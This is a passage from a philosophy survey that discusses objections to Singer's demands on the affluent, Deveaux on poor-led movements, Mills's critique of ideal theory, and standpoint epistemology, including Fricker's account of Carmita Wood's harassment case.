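Sobel notes that the people who make sacrifices to provide aid are typically among the best off, while those who suffer without it are typically among the worst off. He does not claim that this makes the complaint suspect. He also cites Mulgan's observation that the freedom to favor friends and family mostly helps people whose friends and family have money.

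Sobel went further in a later article, *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*. He suggests that if the complaint gave special weight only to the costs to people well enough off to help others, we would suspect that it protects privilege, and that philosophers had consulted the intuitions of the privileged or of people who hoped to join them. This debunking argument applies only if the complaint really does have that form.

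The case of Harriet Tubman, from the same article, suggests that the complaint that a theory demands too much need not depend on treating an affluent person as the normal case. Tubman escaped from slavery and went back to Maryland between 13 and 19 times to free other people, at grave risk to her life and with a head injury that caused seizures. She could probably have made one more trip. If a theory implies that she acted wrongly by not doing so, most people will think that the theory is too demanding. The complaint is much more persuasive when made about Tubman than about Affluent. But the step from Tubman to Affluent's theater tickets is weak, because what morality requires of him may fall far short of any limit on what it can require of her.

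The distinction between doing and allowing also serves poor people. Others are often tempted to sacrifice them for some larger benefit, for instance by clearing their homes to build a road, and a rule that taking someone's home is worse than failing to provide one protects them. Someone can hold that harming is worse than not helping and still think that the rich must help a great deal.

Several philosophers have tried to rescue the demandingness objection. Brian McElwee (2017), in *Demandingness Objections in Ethics*, defends it against the charge that it ranks costs to the comfortable above costs to the poor. Fiona Woollard (2016), in *Dimensions of Demandingness*, suggests that morality should be something we can reasonably expect people to follow, which would explain why the objection focuses on the person who has to act. Sobel thinks this assumes that people have strong reasons to favor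 themselves even when others need far more. It also has to explain why we can reasonably expect Sally to die rather than steal a kidney, and he thinks that explanation will bring back the distinction between causing and allowing harm.

York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, draws a more useful conclusion from the case of a village under threat. The villagers take turns keeping watch, and whoever sees attackers must blow a horn, which may get the guard killed. A guard who has slept safely while others kept watch can't refuse to blow it on the grounds that the sacrifice is too great. So there is no fixed limit on the sacrifice morality can require, and whether a sacrifice is too great depends on the reasons for making it. This version of the complaint is harder to use on behalf of the rich. Affluent has to show that the reasons for giving up the theater, which include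 saving people's lives, are too weak to require a sacrifice that large.

### Slum dwellers as agents

Sally has a larger role in Sobel's version of the story, but she still only waits for a kidney. Deveaux (2021), in *Poverty, Solidarity, and Poor-Led Social Movements*, objects to this way of seeing poor people. She argues that since Singer's article, philosophers have asked whether affluent people and states have duties to the distant poor, what those duties are, and how to motivate people to fulfill them. They have almost always assumed that the governments, institutions, charities and citizens of rich countries will be the ones to bring about justice.

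Deveaux's opening example is a law in the Indian state of Odisha. In October 2017, the state granted land titles to the residents of an estimated 250,000 households in 2,500 slums, about 1.2 million people. The titles are in the names of both spouses. Families can inherit them and borrow against them but can't sell them privately. The law also guarantees essential services such as sanitation, and gives slum dwellers' associations a formal role in planning. Deveaux says this would not have happened without slum dwellers' movements, which had been organizing for decades.

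The case does not fit the donor's question. A family without title to its land may lose its house to the next road scheme, so a gift of bricks could be wasted. The residents wanted the state to change its law, and they were in a position to press for it. Deveaux concludes that chronic poverty involves subordination as well as scarcity. If so, a remedy that outsiders design without consulting poor people leaves part of the problem in place.

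It is less certain how much the case proves. Deveaux did no fieldwork and relied on social scientists' research and the movements' publications. The movements also needed the state government to pass the law, and one success doesn't show how often such campaigns fail. In her earlier article, Deveaux accepted that unjust trade rules are probably among the main causes of poverty in poor countries, and that changing them will take coordinated action by governments.

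A defender of Singer can reply that his principle already covers Odisha. If supporting a slum dwellers' federation prevents more suffering than handing out food, donors who follow the principle should support the federation. Deveaux's example would then improve how the principle is applied without changing it. That reply works if the only reason to listen to poor people is that they know what works. But Deveaux also argues that they are entitled to a central role in deciding what happens to them. The two reasons support different choices when residents want land titles and outside experts can show that spending the same money on mosquito nets would save more lives. Singer's principle favors the nets, but the residents' entitlement is a reason against simply overruling them. Someone who accepts that entitlement has added a principle to Singer's, much as Kittay added one to Rawls's. Political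 theorists who work closely with such movements, in what they call grounded normative theory, have tried to build the entitlement into their methods.

### What the affluent still owe

Igneski (2023), in *Responding to poverty*, agrees with Deveaux that poor people belong at the center of any effective response, but thinks Deveaux unnecessarily shifts the moral burden away from the affluent. Igneski holds that affluent people still have duties, both because they are often complicit in poverty and because they have the means to reduce it. In *A Kantian Moral Response to Poverty*, she argues that even unorganized collections of people, such as "the affluent", can have duties, which their members can begin to fulfill by helping to form groups that can act.

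Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate who should pay from who should decide. Deveaux gives the example of a mining company that has ruined a region's farming. The company is responsible for the damage and has the power to stop it, but it would be a poor choice to direct the region's recovery because it has an interest in mining. It can owe the farmers a great deal of money without getting to decide how they spend it. The remaining dispute is about emphasis. Deveaux doubts that moral arguments about duty move many affluent people, and she would rather ask them to support poor-led movements out of solidarity. Igneski's objection has some force here, because what the rich owe doesn't depend on whether an argument persuades them.

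If poor people are agents, they presumably have duties as well. Deveaux is reluctant to say that they have any special duty to fight poverty, and it seems harsh to add to the responsibilities of people who are struggling to eat. But someone who is owed things but owes nothing is in the position of a patient rather than an agent. A residents' association could hardly work if its members had no obligations to one another.

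Matthews (2023), a political scientist at Rhodes University in South Africa, supports Deveaux's general approach but doubts that outsiders can easily tell which organizations poor people lead and which act on their behalf. One of Deveaux's own examples, the Muungano Alliance, shows the difficulty. It represents more than 100,000 people in Kenya's informal settlements and consists of a federation of slum dwellers' groups, a fund for the urban poor, and an organization that gives professional and technical support. Its members may well be in charge, but a philosopher in Canada reading its website can't be sure who wrote the text. Groups with professional help are also the most likely to have a website. Matthews also asks Deveaux to explain what we learn by listening to poor people's own accounts. A slum dweller knows what it is like to expect eviction, but she may know no more than a donor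 about why land in her city is so expensive.

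## Idealization and the argument that ideal theory is ideology

Rawls was simplifying when he set aside people who need lifelong care. Every theorist has to simplify, so critics can't fault a moral theory just for omitting things. They need a test that separates harmless simplifications from harmful ones. The Jamaican philosopher Charles Mills took such a test from Onora O'Neill and used it to argue that the leading method in political philosophy protects privilege.

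### Abstraction and idealization

In *Abstraction, Idealization and Ideology in Ethics* (1987), O'Neill, a British philosopher, noted that Burke, Bentham, Hegel and Marx seldom agreed but all complained that certain ethical theories were too abstract. In *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries* (1989), O'Neill argued that such complaints are often about idealization rather than abstraction. A theorist who abstracts leaves out a feature, so the reasoning doesn't depend on whether people have it, while a theorist who idealizes relies on a feature that the people in question don't have.

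The rule that nobody may go to prison without a trial is an abstraction. It doesn't mention anyone's sex, wealth or religion, and it holds whatever these are. By contrast, the claim that any wage a worker accepts is fair, because she could have taken a better offer elsewhere, idealizes the worker. If there is only one employer in town and she has to feed her children tonight, the reasoning doesn't apply to her.

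O'Neill's examples of idealization include the perfectly informed and consistent choosers of rational choice theory, who match no actual human being, and individuals who don't depend on one another. She thinks such models are "enhanced" versions of real people, and that they make anyone who doesn't match them look defective. Her test case is poor women in poor countries, who raise children, grow crops and do insecure paid work while other people control most of their circumstances.

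Rawls both abstracts and idealizes. He abstracts by supposing that the people in his original position know less about themselves than real people do. He also needed them to care about the next generation, so he suggested thinking of them as heads or representatives of families. This idealizes the family by assuming that one member can fairly speak for the rest. O'Neill says this assumption hides the question of justice between men and women.

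Her distinction is useful, but theorists can't use it to decide what they may leave out. An economist who studies American wages without mentioning race assumes nothing false but will still miss a great deal.

### Mills's argument

Mills (2005), in *“Ideal Theory” as Ideology*, used O'Neill's distinction to attack a whole way of doing philosophy. He reprinted the article, lightly revised, in *Black Rights/White Wrongs* (2017).

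Mills objects to studying a thing through a model of how it would work if it were perfect. He accepts that all ethicists appeal to ideals, since they ask how things ought to be. Physicists can treat a smooth Teflon-coated plane in a vacuum as nearly frictionless, but if the surface is Velcro, they have to study the plane itself. Mills thinks actual societies, with their histories of conquest, slavery and the subordination of women, are much more like the Velcro plane. He calls a theory ideal when its author relies on idealization "to the exclusion, or at least marginalization, of the actual".

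Mills lists six assumptions that ideal theorists tend to make. The right-hand column of the table illustrates what each one can hide.

| Subject | What the theorist assumes | What may go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Society | It consists of separate, equal individuals. | A landlord can evict the tenant he is bargaining with. |
| Capacities | People reason far better than anyone really does. | A woman who never went to school has to sign a contract. |
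| Oppression | The theorist can leave it for later. | A family is poor because the state took its land. |
| Institutions | Families, courts and markets work as they should. | A wife who gave up her career can't afford to leave. |
| Knowledge | Only selfishness and the difficulty of the subject cloud people's judgment. | Textbooks teach children that enslaved people were happy. |
| Compliance | Everyone obeys just rules. | Employers ignore the law against discrimination. |

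His argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. The point of ethics is to guide action and make people and the world better.
2. Ideal theorists make most or all of the six assumptions, and so say little about oppression.
3. These assumptions come closest to the experience of middle- and upper-class white men, who make up a disproportionate share of professional philosophers.
4. There is no good reason to think that ignoring oppression is the best way to end it.
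5. So the best explanation of ideal theory's dominance is the experience and interests of the people who practice it.
6. People who rely on a theory that ignores oppression will lack the concepts they need to end it.
7. So ideal theory is an ideology, a distorted set of ideas that reflects a group's privilege and helps to perpetuate it.

### Whether moral theory has to be useful

Mills calls it uncontroversial that ethics should improve the world, but some philosophers dispute it. As Jordan Walters explains in *Non-ideal Theory as Ideology*, the most utopian theorists want to tell us what to think about justice, not what to do. Mills says it would be astonishing for an ethicist to take this view, but astonishment isn't much of an argument against it. A truth about justice might be worth knowing even if nobody could act on it, just as galaxies can be worth studying even if nobody will ever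 visit them.

Rawls, however, acknowledged that actual injustices are the "pressing and urgent matters", and said that beginning with ideal theory is the only basis for understanding them systematically. Mills can therefore judge ideal theory by whether it helps us understand actual injustices, a standard that Rawls accepted.

### How many theorists fit the description

Rawls fits Mills's list well, but Singer doesn't, because he wrote about famine relief on the assumption that most people would not do their share. A critic can still accuse Singer of silence on oppression, since he doesn't ask what colonial rule had done to Bengal, but a theory with that fault is still about the actual world.

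*Ideal Theory in Social Ontology as Ideology* (2025), an article about how philosophers describe groups and institutions, treats ideal and non-ideal theory as two ends of a continuum. This seems right, and it makes Mills's accusation a matter of degree too. The more a theorist's conclusions depend on the six assumptions, the stronger the case against the theorist.

### Whose experience the assumptions fit

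Nobody, however privileged, lives in a society where everyone obeys just rules. Mills needs only the claim that privileged people live closest to that ideal and so are least likely to notice how far society falls short of it.

That claim is plausible for some of the assumptions. A man the police have never stopped can easily suppose that they treat everybody fairly. Walters gives the example of a committee that plans a subway and forgets to include elevators. None of its members is prejudiced against wheelchair users, but they all think of public transportation as a way of moving people like themselves. By contrast, the assumption that people calculate perfectly doesn't fit a banker much better than it fits a bus driver. A critic therefore has to make the third step of the argument separately for each assumption.

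### Why ideal theory became dominant

Mills thinks philosophers came to favor ideal theory without conspiring to do so. In his account, they mistook their own lives for life in general, their profession rewarded abstract work, and few of them belonged to groups with a reason to want something else. This is a better explanation than self-interest alone, and it resembles the way judges and prison experts favored the school of criminology that suited their work.

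Mills has evidence that philosophers neglected race. Walters quotes his observation that a five-volume collection of 88 essays on Rawls, published in 1999, contained only one about race, by the African American philosopher Laurence Thomas. Mills also points out that when Rawls died, some thirty years after publishing *A Theory of Justice*, he had still not moved on to the urgent matters.

Another example is Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick, a libertarian, argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly, and that victims of unjust acquisition are entitled to have it put right. It's hard to think of clearer violations of property rights than the seizure of Native American land and the enslavement of Africans, yet Nozick's readers rarely discussed reparations. Walters counted the publications that cite the book and mention "reparations", and found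 18 in the first ten years, 31 in the next ten, 78 in the ten after that, and 293 between 2004 and 2014. Scholars also published more in each decade, so it's unclear from these figures how much of the increase was due to Mills. Some readers saw the connection to reparations early, including Bernard Williams, who reviewed the book in 1975.

Nozick had already stated a principle of rectifying past injustice that his readers could easily have applied to slavery, but they ignored it. Mills blames this partly on Nozick's fanciful account of how a state might arise and partly on white philosophers' lack of interest. If they were uninterested, they would probably have neglected race whatever method they used, which is a problem for Mills's argument.

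Other evidence in *Black Rights/White Wrongs* suggests the same thing. Mills complains that historians cleaned up the story of slavery, sociologists failed to confront white domination, and political scientists treated racism as an exception in a basically egalitarian country. These scholars were studying actual societies. His work on white ignorance offers a more general explanation of such failures, one that doesn't depend on idealization. The fifth step in his argument therefore looks weak. Who the philosophers were may explain their silence about race quite well, but it explains their method less well. Many of them may have adopted Rawls's method because his book was impressive.

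### Whether we need a theory of justice first

Rawls gave a good reason for postponing the study of oppression, although Mills thinks nobody could. Rawls wrote that non-ideal theory lacks an aim until we have at least an outline of the ideal. A person who calls a society unjust must have some idea of what justice would be.

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, gave a speech in 1852 about what the Fourth of July meant to a slave. He praised the principles of liberty and independence that white Americans were celebrating and said they did not extend to him. Douglass needed an ideal to make this argument, but he didn't need a description of a perfectly just society or an agreement among philosophers about how such a society would distribute income. Mills says that non-ideal theorists use ideals too, so he can accept the first half of Rawls's point and reject the second.

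The American philosopher Tommie Shelby defended Rawls on race, the subject that mattered most to Mills. Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talents and willingness to use them have the same prospects, whatever class they come from. Shelby argued in 2004 that putting this principle into practice would remove much of the disadvantage that Black Americans inherit from past racism. In a reply that became a chapter of *Black Rights/White Wrongs*, Mills objected that Rawls had designed the principle for a society without a history of racial injustice, and that a society with such a history needs principles for correcting it.

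Suppose two children are equally poor and equally talented, but one is white and the other is Black. The Black child's family is poor because the government denied her grandfather a home loan on the basis of race. Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity entitles both children to good schools and an equal chance at good jobs, but to nothing more. Many people would think the Black child's family is also owed something for the house it never got to buy, and we can't work out from Rawls's principle how much, or who should pay.

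Shelby answered that ideal theory and the theory of correcting injustice complement each other. He argued that we can't say someone deserves redress without an account of what justice required. This is true of the grandfather. But to condemn what happened to him, the principle we need is that governments mustn't refuse people loans because of their race, and we can accept that without working out the rest of a just society. Harder questions, such as how equal the two families should eventually be, may well require more of Rawls's theory.

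Mills himself ended up using Rawls's veil of ignorance. In a book he wrote with the political theorist Carole Pateman, he imagined people behind the veil who know that their society has a history of racial domination but don't know their own race, and who must choose principles for repairing the damage. This is still an idealization, since nobody can really forget their race, but Mills evidently didn't think that was a reason to reject the device.

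### Whether idealization is the fault

Leif Hancox-Li argued in 2017 that the distinction Mills took from O'Neill, between abstraction and idealization, can't serve Mills's purpose. Either the distinction depends on what a model is for, or every model in political theory contains idealizations, including the ones Mills liked. A planner estimating the driving time between two cities can treat cars as points without length, but someone designing a parking garage can't. Scientists also learn much from assumptions they know to be false. Hancox-Li agreed with Mills that political theorists should pay more attention to oppression based on race, class and gender, but thought there were better reasons for this.

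Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò's *Uncommon Features* (2022) takes up another of Hancox-Li's points, that people make claims about the actual world when they draw conclusions from a model, but the model itself makes none. A philosopher can describe a society without racism without claiming that the United States is one. But she would be wrong to conclude that, because laws that ignore race would be fair in the imaginary society, they must be fair in Mississippi.

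This identifies the mistake more precisely than Mills does, and it can account for a case he cites. Susan Moller Okin used Rawls's original position to think about marriage, and pointed out that wives who have sacrificed careers to raise children can't leave as easily as their husbands can. Mills comments that nobody could derive this from the concept of equality, and that a theorist who lets such facts guide the theory is no longer doing ideal theory. He is right that Okin's argument relies heavily on the facts. But she put them into an idealized model, which helped her show why they matter.

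Táíwò also gives a counterexample to the idea that ideal theory belongs to the privileged. After colonial rule ended, the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu proposed a form of African democracy in which representatives would govern by consensus, without competing parties. He drew mostly on the history of the Ashanti, in what is now Ghana, but intended the proposal for the whole continent, so it was highly idealized from the point of view of someone in Guinea-Bissau. Táíwò argues that Wiredu generalized because he was responding to colonialism, and that a theory tied to each country's history could hardly have guided so many different peoples.

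Mills could deny that Wiredu was an ideal theorist, since Wiredu was thinking about the damage that colonial rule had done. That reply saves his thesis, but if a theory stops being ideal as soon as its author takes oppression seriously, then ideal theorists neglect oppression by definition, and their method doesn't explain why.

### What patriarchy leaves out

Mills wanted philosophers to keep general concepts because, he argued, people who give them up can no longer demand justice for women or Black people in terms that apply to everybody. He recommended abstractions that describe domination instead of hiding it, such as patriarchy, white supremacy and capitalism. The concept of sexual harassment is a narrower example. Men's magazines had long printed cartoons of bosses chasing secretaries around desks, and the new concept made it easier to see that such behavior was wrong and helped keep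 women down at work.

Youjin Kong (2017), in *“Non-Idealizing Abstraction” as Ideology*, objects that these abstractions can be ideological too. Oppressed people also differ in power, and those with more of it have more say in what a concept like patriarchy covers. Kong argues that the concept has sometimes marginalized women in the Third World, whose oppression has several sources. Suppose a theorist takes the typical victim of patriarchy to be a housewife whose husband won't let her work. The theory will describe the housewife's problem better than that of her maid, who is also a victim of patriarchy and who leaves her own children every morning to look after the housewife's.

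Critics made the same objection to Gilligan. Mills can meet it in part by adding concepts for race, class and empire, but he could not claim that the improved list was complete. Kong suggests that theorists should stop declaring any abstraction free of idealization and keep its meaning open to revision by the people it has left out. On this view, whether patriarchy is a good concept depends partly on who can correct it.

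### Turning the charge on non-ideal theory

Walters uses Mills's form of argument against Mills's own side. He divides the argument into an epistemic claim, that a method leaves out important injustices, and a functional claim, that theorists use the method because it lets them put off dealing with those injustices. He then applies both claims to Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017), a study of employers' power over their workers.

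Anderson reports that some workers wear diapers because their bosses refuse them bathroom breaks, and that others face pressure to support their employer's favorite candidate. She recommends making it easier to quit, limiting employers by law, guaranteeing workers certain constitutional rights, and giving them a voice in management. A revolutionary might say that these reforms treat capitalism as fixed and so distract people from the real cause of the abuse. Matthew Adams, whom Walters cites, makes a related criticism when he connects philosophers' suspicion of ideal theory with the spread of managerial attitudes in universities, where research has to look useful.

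Walters assumes that non-ideal theorists favor gradual, achievable reforms. Many do, but Mills's definition doesn't require it. Mills took Marx as one of his models, and a theorist who studies actual oppression may conclude that only a revolution would end it. The criticism therefore applies only to cautious reformers who are wrong about what causes the abuses.

But Walters's comparison does expose a weakness in Mills's argument. The only evidence that Anderson's method protects capitalism is that it leaves something out and that the omission would be convenient for capitalists. Mills has more evidence of omission, but he infers in much the same way that ideal theory protects white privilege. Anyone who finds the inference hasty in Anderson's case should be cautious about it in Rawls's.

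Walters also suggests that the whole debate about method is ideological, because it flatters philosophers by implying that people must wait for the right theory before they can change society. He thinks that movements such as the civil rights campaign have changed philosophers' minds more often than the reverse, and recommends moving between ideal and non-ideal theory as a problem requires. In a 2026 article, Jasper Friedrich describes ideal theory as a kind of fetishism, in Marx's sense of treating something people have made as though it had powers of its own. A philosopher could make this mistake with a theory of oppression as well as with a blueprint for a just society.

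### Which claims the argument supports

Mills takes the claim of narrow authorship as a premise, which the surveys of professors support. His argument most strongly supports the claim of neglect. Rawls thought that race and sex should not determine a person's prospects, so his long silence about racism was a failure by his own standards. The argument also supports the claim that theories assume a default person, where theorists assume that families, courts and police work as they should.

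Mills's claim that ideal theory "can only serve the interests of the privileged" remains largely unproven. Rawls's best-known principle allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off people in society, and a government that followed it would probably tax the privileged heavily. To show that the theory has served the privileged anyway, a critic would need evidence about its effects, for instance that judges or officials who learned their politics from Rawls did less about racial injustice than others did.

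Ideal theorists can keep their models and go on asking what a perfectly just society would be like, but Mills gives them good reason to stop insisting that this question has to come first. A Rawlsian can work out what a fair school system would look like while a colleague finds out how the schools in her city came to be segregated. If both are advising the same school board, though, the board will need the colleague's answer before it can decide what to do about the segregation.

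## Standpoint theory and moral knowledge

Mills thought philosophers should study actual oppression, and Kong thought that people whom a concept leaves out should be able to revise it. Both proposals rely on the idea that disadvantaged people know things that comfortable philosophers don't. Since the 1970s, standpoint theorists have tried to explain what those things are and how people come to know them. They began with knowledge of society, such as how employers treat workers, and it is less clear that their theory also applies to knowledge of right and wrong.

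### From Hegel's slave to the outsider within

Standpoint theorists usually trace their idea to the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, Hegel described a slave who gains self-consciousness by struggling against a master and doing physical work that changes the world. His readers concluded that slavery can be understood better from the slave's side than from the master's. Marx, Engels and the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács made a similar claim about the proletariat, the class that lives by working for wages.

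Feminists adapted the Marxist version. The political philosopher Nancy Hartsock argued that the cleaning and caring work women do could be a starting point for understanding society. She quoted a scene from Marilyn French's novel *The Women's Room* in which Mira washes a toilet that three males use, and decides that women are saner than men because they are in touch with necessity. The sociologist Dorothy Smith explained why men might miss this. According to Harding's *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), Smith argued that women's care for bodies and houses frees men for abstract thought, and that the better women do this work, the less men notice that it is work.

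Another sociologist, Patricia Hill Collins, wrote about Black women as "outsiders within". A Black woman with a university post, for example, hears how professors talk among themselves and knows how the university treats people unlike most of them. Sandra Harding, an American philosopher, turned such observations into a theory of how to do research. Alison Wylie, a philosopher of science who studies archaeology, later reformulated standpoint theory to answer its critics.

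### Three theses and a fourth that standpoint theorists reject

Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, divides standpoint theory into three theses.

- The situated knowledge thesis is that people's social identity and material circumstances affect what they experience, and so shape and limit what they know.
- The epistemic privilege thesis is that people can draw some advantage in knowledge from a position of powerlessness.
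- The achievement thesis is that nobody has a standpoint just because of their social location. People reach one through critical reflection and collective struggle.

An example from the philosopher Terri Elliot helps show how the theses fit together. A person who can walk approaches a building and sees an entrance, while a person in a wheelchair sees a flight of stairs with no ramp. Her social location is enough for her to notice the stairs, but not to know why architects keep leaving out ramps or what a blind visitor would need. To find out, she would have to talk to other disabled people and learn how buildings get approved, which someone who can walk could also do.

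Critics often accuse standpoint theorists of holding the automatic privilege thesis, that marginalized people know better simply because they are marginalized. Wylie calls the thesis untenable and argues that standpoint theory doesn't need it. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, points out that the thesis also can't explain why some oppressed people sincerely accept the ideologies that justify their treatment.

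Toole thinks the confusion arises because writers use "epistemic privilege" for two different things. One is the advantages of a social location, such as first-hand evidence of mistreatment, which only people in that location can have, though not all of them do. The other is the privilege of a standpoint, which comes from understanding how the mistreatment works. In her view, being marginalized is neither necessary nor sufficient for that understanding, so a man can reach a feminist standpoint. Other standpoint theorists disagree, including Sharon Crasnow, who has written that marginalization is necessary for epistemic privilege, though not sufficient.

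### How powerlessness might help

Toole defines an advantage in knowledge by adapting an example about two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. They are peers if they are equally likely to get the answer right. One has an advantage if she is more likely to be right, which Toole says happens when she has more relevant evidence or reasons better with it. This definition is a little too broad, because more evidence gives someone an advantage only if other things are equal. A friend who has read the bill but drunk too much wine may do worse than a sober friend who is guessing. Similarly, a person may have a lot of experience of poverty and still be wrong about its causes.

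Standpoint theorists give several reasons why marginalized people might have more evidence about their own oppression, or reason better about it.

Oppressed people may gain insight from having to understand both their own world and that of the people with power over them. In colonial New Zealand, the Māori had to learn English, but the colonizers could get by without learning Māori. A live-in maid likewise needs to know her employer's moods and opinions, while the employer may never wonder about hers. The employer may even misread the maid, because, as Tilton notes, oppressed people sometimes act out a stereotype when it is safer to do so. A maid who seems cheerful every morning may be acting that way to keep her job.

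Experience also trains people's attention. The philosopher Quill Kukla calls the resulting habits "second nature". A teenager whom security guards follow around shops will probably get quicker at spotting them than a teenager they ignore.

Marginalized people also have stronger motives to understand existing arrangements, because those arrangements harm them. Tilton adds that they feel a conflict between prevailing stereotypes and what they know about themselves. A poor woman with two jobs who hears that poor people are lazy has evidence that the stereotype is false, and a reason to look for a better explanation of her poverty. Philosophers have also used computer simulations to study how such advantages in knowledge could arise.

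All these reasons apply best to particular subjects. The maid may understand her employer well without knowing anything about the immigration laws that keep her dependent on him. Tilton doesn't list the subjects on which marginalization helps, because she agrees with Wylie that only empirical research can identify them.

On Toole's account, experience becomes a standpoint through consciousness-raising. People meet in groups, look for what their experiences have in common, and work out what explains it. She compares this to medical training, which gives doctors concepts for interpreting symptoms that the patient has also noticed. Once people have the concept of colorism, or prejudice in favor of lighter skin, they are more likely to notice that the magazine covers they already see feature light-skinned Black actresses more often than dark-skinned ones.

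### Carmita Wood's reasons

The best-known example of a missing concept is the case of Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University. *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (Vanello, 2025) quotes an account of it by the American feminist Susan Brownmiller. An eminent scientist used to brush against Wood's breasts while reaching for papers. After a Christmas party he cornered her in an elevator and kissed her. She began taking the stairs, and the stress gave her chronic pains in her back and neck. She asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and quit after eight years in the job. When she applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left. Ashamed and unable to describe what had happened, she said her reasons were personal, and the office turned her down.

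In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the British philosopher Miranda Fricker used this story to illustrate hermeneutical injustice, which people suffer when they lack the concepts to make sense of a wrong they experience. She had argued in her 1999 article *Epistemic Oppression and Epistemic Privilege* that the powerful have an unfair advantage in shaping how people understand the social world, so the lack of a concept isn't just bad luck. The scientist had no term for his behavior either, but he didn't need one. Women who compared such experiences in the 1970s came to call them sexual harassment, and after that anyone could use the concept, including officials who handle claims for benefits.

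It's not obvious how much Wood failed to understand. She knew enough to avoid the elevator. Perhaps she knew that the scientist was wronging her and only lacked a description that an official would accept as a reason for leaving a job. In that case, the women's discussions gave them a way to communicate a moral truth they already knew. But her shame suggests that she may partly have seen the matter as a private embarrassment, and if so, the discussions could also have taught women like her something about right and wrong.

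### Strong objectivity

Researchers who studied workplaces before the 1970s failed to discover sexual harassment, though they might have been expected to. Harding argues that such failures occur because scientists who check one another's work catch the errors of individuals but not an assumption that all of them share. She concludes that the usual standards of objectivity are too weak. Her alternative, strong objectivity, requires researchers to examine their own assumptions and social position as critically as they examine their data.

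In the 1995 article *Strong objectivity*, Harding argues that neutrality, which many people equate with objectivity, gets in the way of it when distorting interests have already shaped the research. Neutrality then leaves the distortion in place, as when a referee impartially enforces rules that one team wrote to suit itself.

Harding recommends starting research from the lives of marginalized people. She means that researchers should draw their questions from those lives, and she says that the answers often lie elsewhere. If a cleaner can't get to work by five in the morning, a researcher might ask about public transportation and find the answer in the minutes of a planning committee the cleaner has never heard of. Starting from the cleaner's life doesn't guarantee that the researcher will reach the right answer.

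Moral philosophers can use Harding's method too, as Kittay's work on dependency shows. Other readers of Rawls could have found the gap Kittay found in his theory by starting, as she did, from the life of a disabled child's carer, even if they had no disabled child themselves.

The method has a better record in the sciences, where researchers can check the answers. Wylie and Lynn Hankinson Nelson describe how archaeologists who paid attention to gender studied ancient netting and basketry and found evidence that led the field to re-examine established hypotheses. Other archaeologists could check this work by examining the baskets, but a philosopher who doubts Kittay's principle of care has no similar evidence to examine.

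### Whether the advantage extends to moral truths

The moral judgment in Wood's case combines the principle that it is wrong to make someone's job depend on putting up with sexual advances with the fact that Wood's job did depend on this. Women in her position clearly had better evidence of the fact, but it is harder to say whether they also had better evidence for the principle. According to *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions* (Walter and Mossner 2026), some standpoint theorists, such as Nicole Dular, extend the advantage to morality in general.

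The philosopher Lidal Dror argued in 2023 that the oppressed have no advantage here that others couldn't in principle acquire. As Vanello reports, Dror holds that oppression is wrong mostly because of objective facts about how people are treated, for instance that they have less freedom than others, and that anyone can learn these facts. Dror imagines Jane, a white activist who has learned everything about the oppression of Black Americans that a person can know without being Black. Jane doesn't know how it feels to be a Black woman facing discrimination, but Dror denies that this makes her worse at understanding how racism works.

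Dror accepts that oppressed people tend to know more about oppression because they have more evidence and stronger motives. But other people can learn about it by joining picket lines, volunteering with organizations that help vulnerable women, and reading what oppressed people have written. Dror makes an exception for claims whose truth depends on how people feel, such as whether a remark is hurtful. The people it hurts know this first, though they can tell others.

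This seems right about what is possible, and it explains how people who were never enslaved could know that slavery was wrong. But Jane is an imaginary person who has already learned everything. A real Jane would get much of her knowledge from Black Americans who wrote and testified about their lives, and she would know far less if shame or fear had silenced them, as they nearly silenced Wood. So the fact that knowledge is open to everyone in principle does little to help a philosopher who hasn't read any of this testimony.

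### What people learn by being wronged

Vanello argues that Dror overlooks a part of a wrong that only its victims can fully understand. A woman who has been sexually harassed has to make sense of herself as someone to whom this happened, and doing so hurts long after the harassment ends. Vanello thinks this pain is part of what makes harassment wrong, so understanding what the pain is like means understanding part of the wrong. Victims who reflect on their experience can also work out which features of the event justify their feelings, and so develop a general understanding of it.

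Vanello's main comparison is with Holocaust survivors. A historian may know far more than a survivor about what led to the Holocaust, but nobody would treat the historian's lecture as a substitute for the survivor's testimony. Survivors don't gain this understanding automatically. The philosopher Avishai Margalit, whom Vanello quotes, says that all people who suffer evil are equally qualified to attest to their suffering but differ greatly in their ability to explain it to others.

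Vanello limits victims' distinctive understanding to the particular wrong they suffered, and doesn't say that they know better overall. Other people can still explain why harassment is wrong and recognize it when it happens on a bus. Victims can help them do both. Vanello suggests thinking of victims who have reflected on their experience as moral trainers.

One might object that harassment is wrong even if the victim shrugs it off, so the pain can't be essential to the wrong. Vanello calls the pain only an aspect of the wrong, which avoids the objection but also limits what follows for moral theory. A theorist can take the pain into account without knowing what it is like, as long as she knows that it happens, how long it lasts and what it does to people's lives, and victims can tell her these things. If she doesn't ask, she may overlook the harm to Wood that continued after she left the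 elevator.

Walter and Mossner defend a stronger view, on which some knowledge of oppression is essentially emotional and so unavailable to people who don't experience it. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Peter Goldie, someone works out from the temperature and the thickness of the ice that a frozen lake is dangerous, then slips and hears the ice crack. The danger hasn't changed, but she now thinks of it in a completely different way. Walter and Mossner also cite the writer Julia Serano, who knew before her gender transition that women face discrimination, but says she understood it properly only after men had shouted at her as a woman.

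They think the difference has practical effects. An outsider might learn from victims that groping and catcalling count as harassment, but fail to recognize it when a man tells a woman she should smile more often. If he adds that to his list of examples, he may still miss a senior woman's half-joking comment about a junior colleague's lips the next day. He can never finish the list, whereas people who have lived with harassment recognize the pattern.

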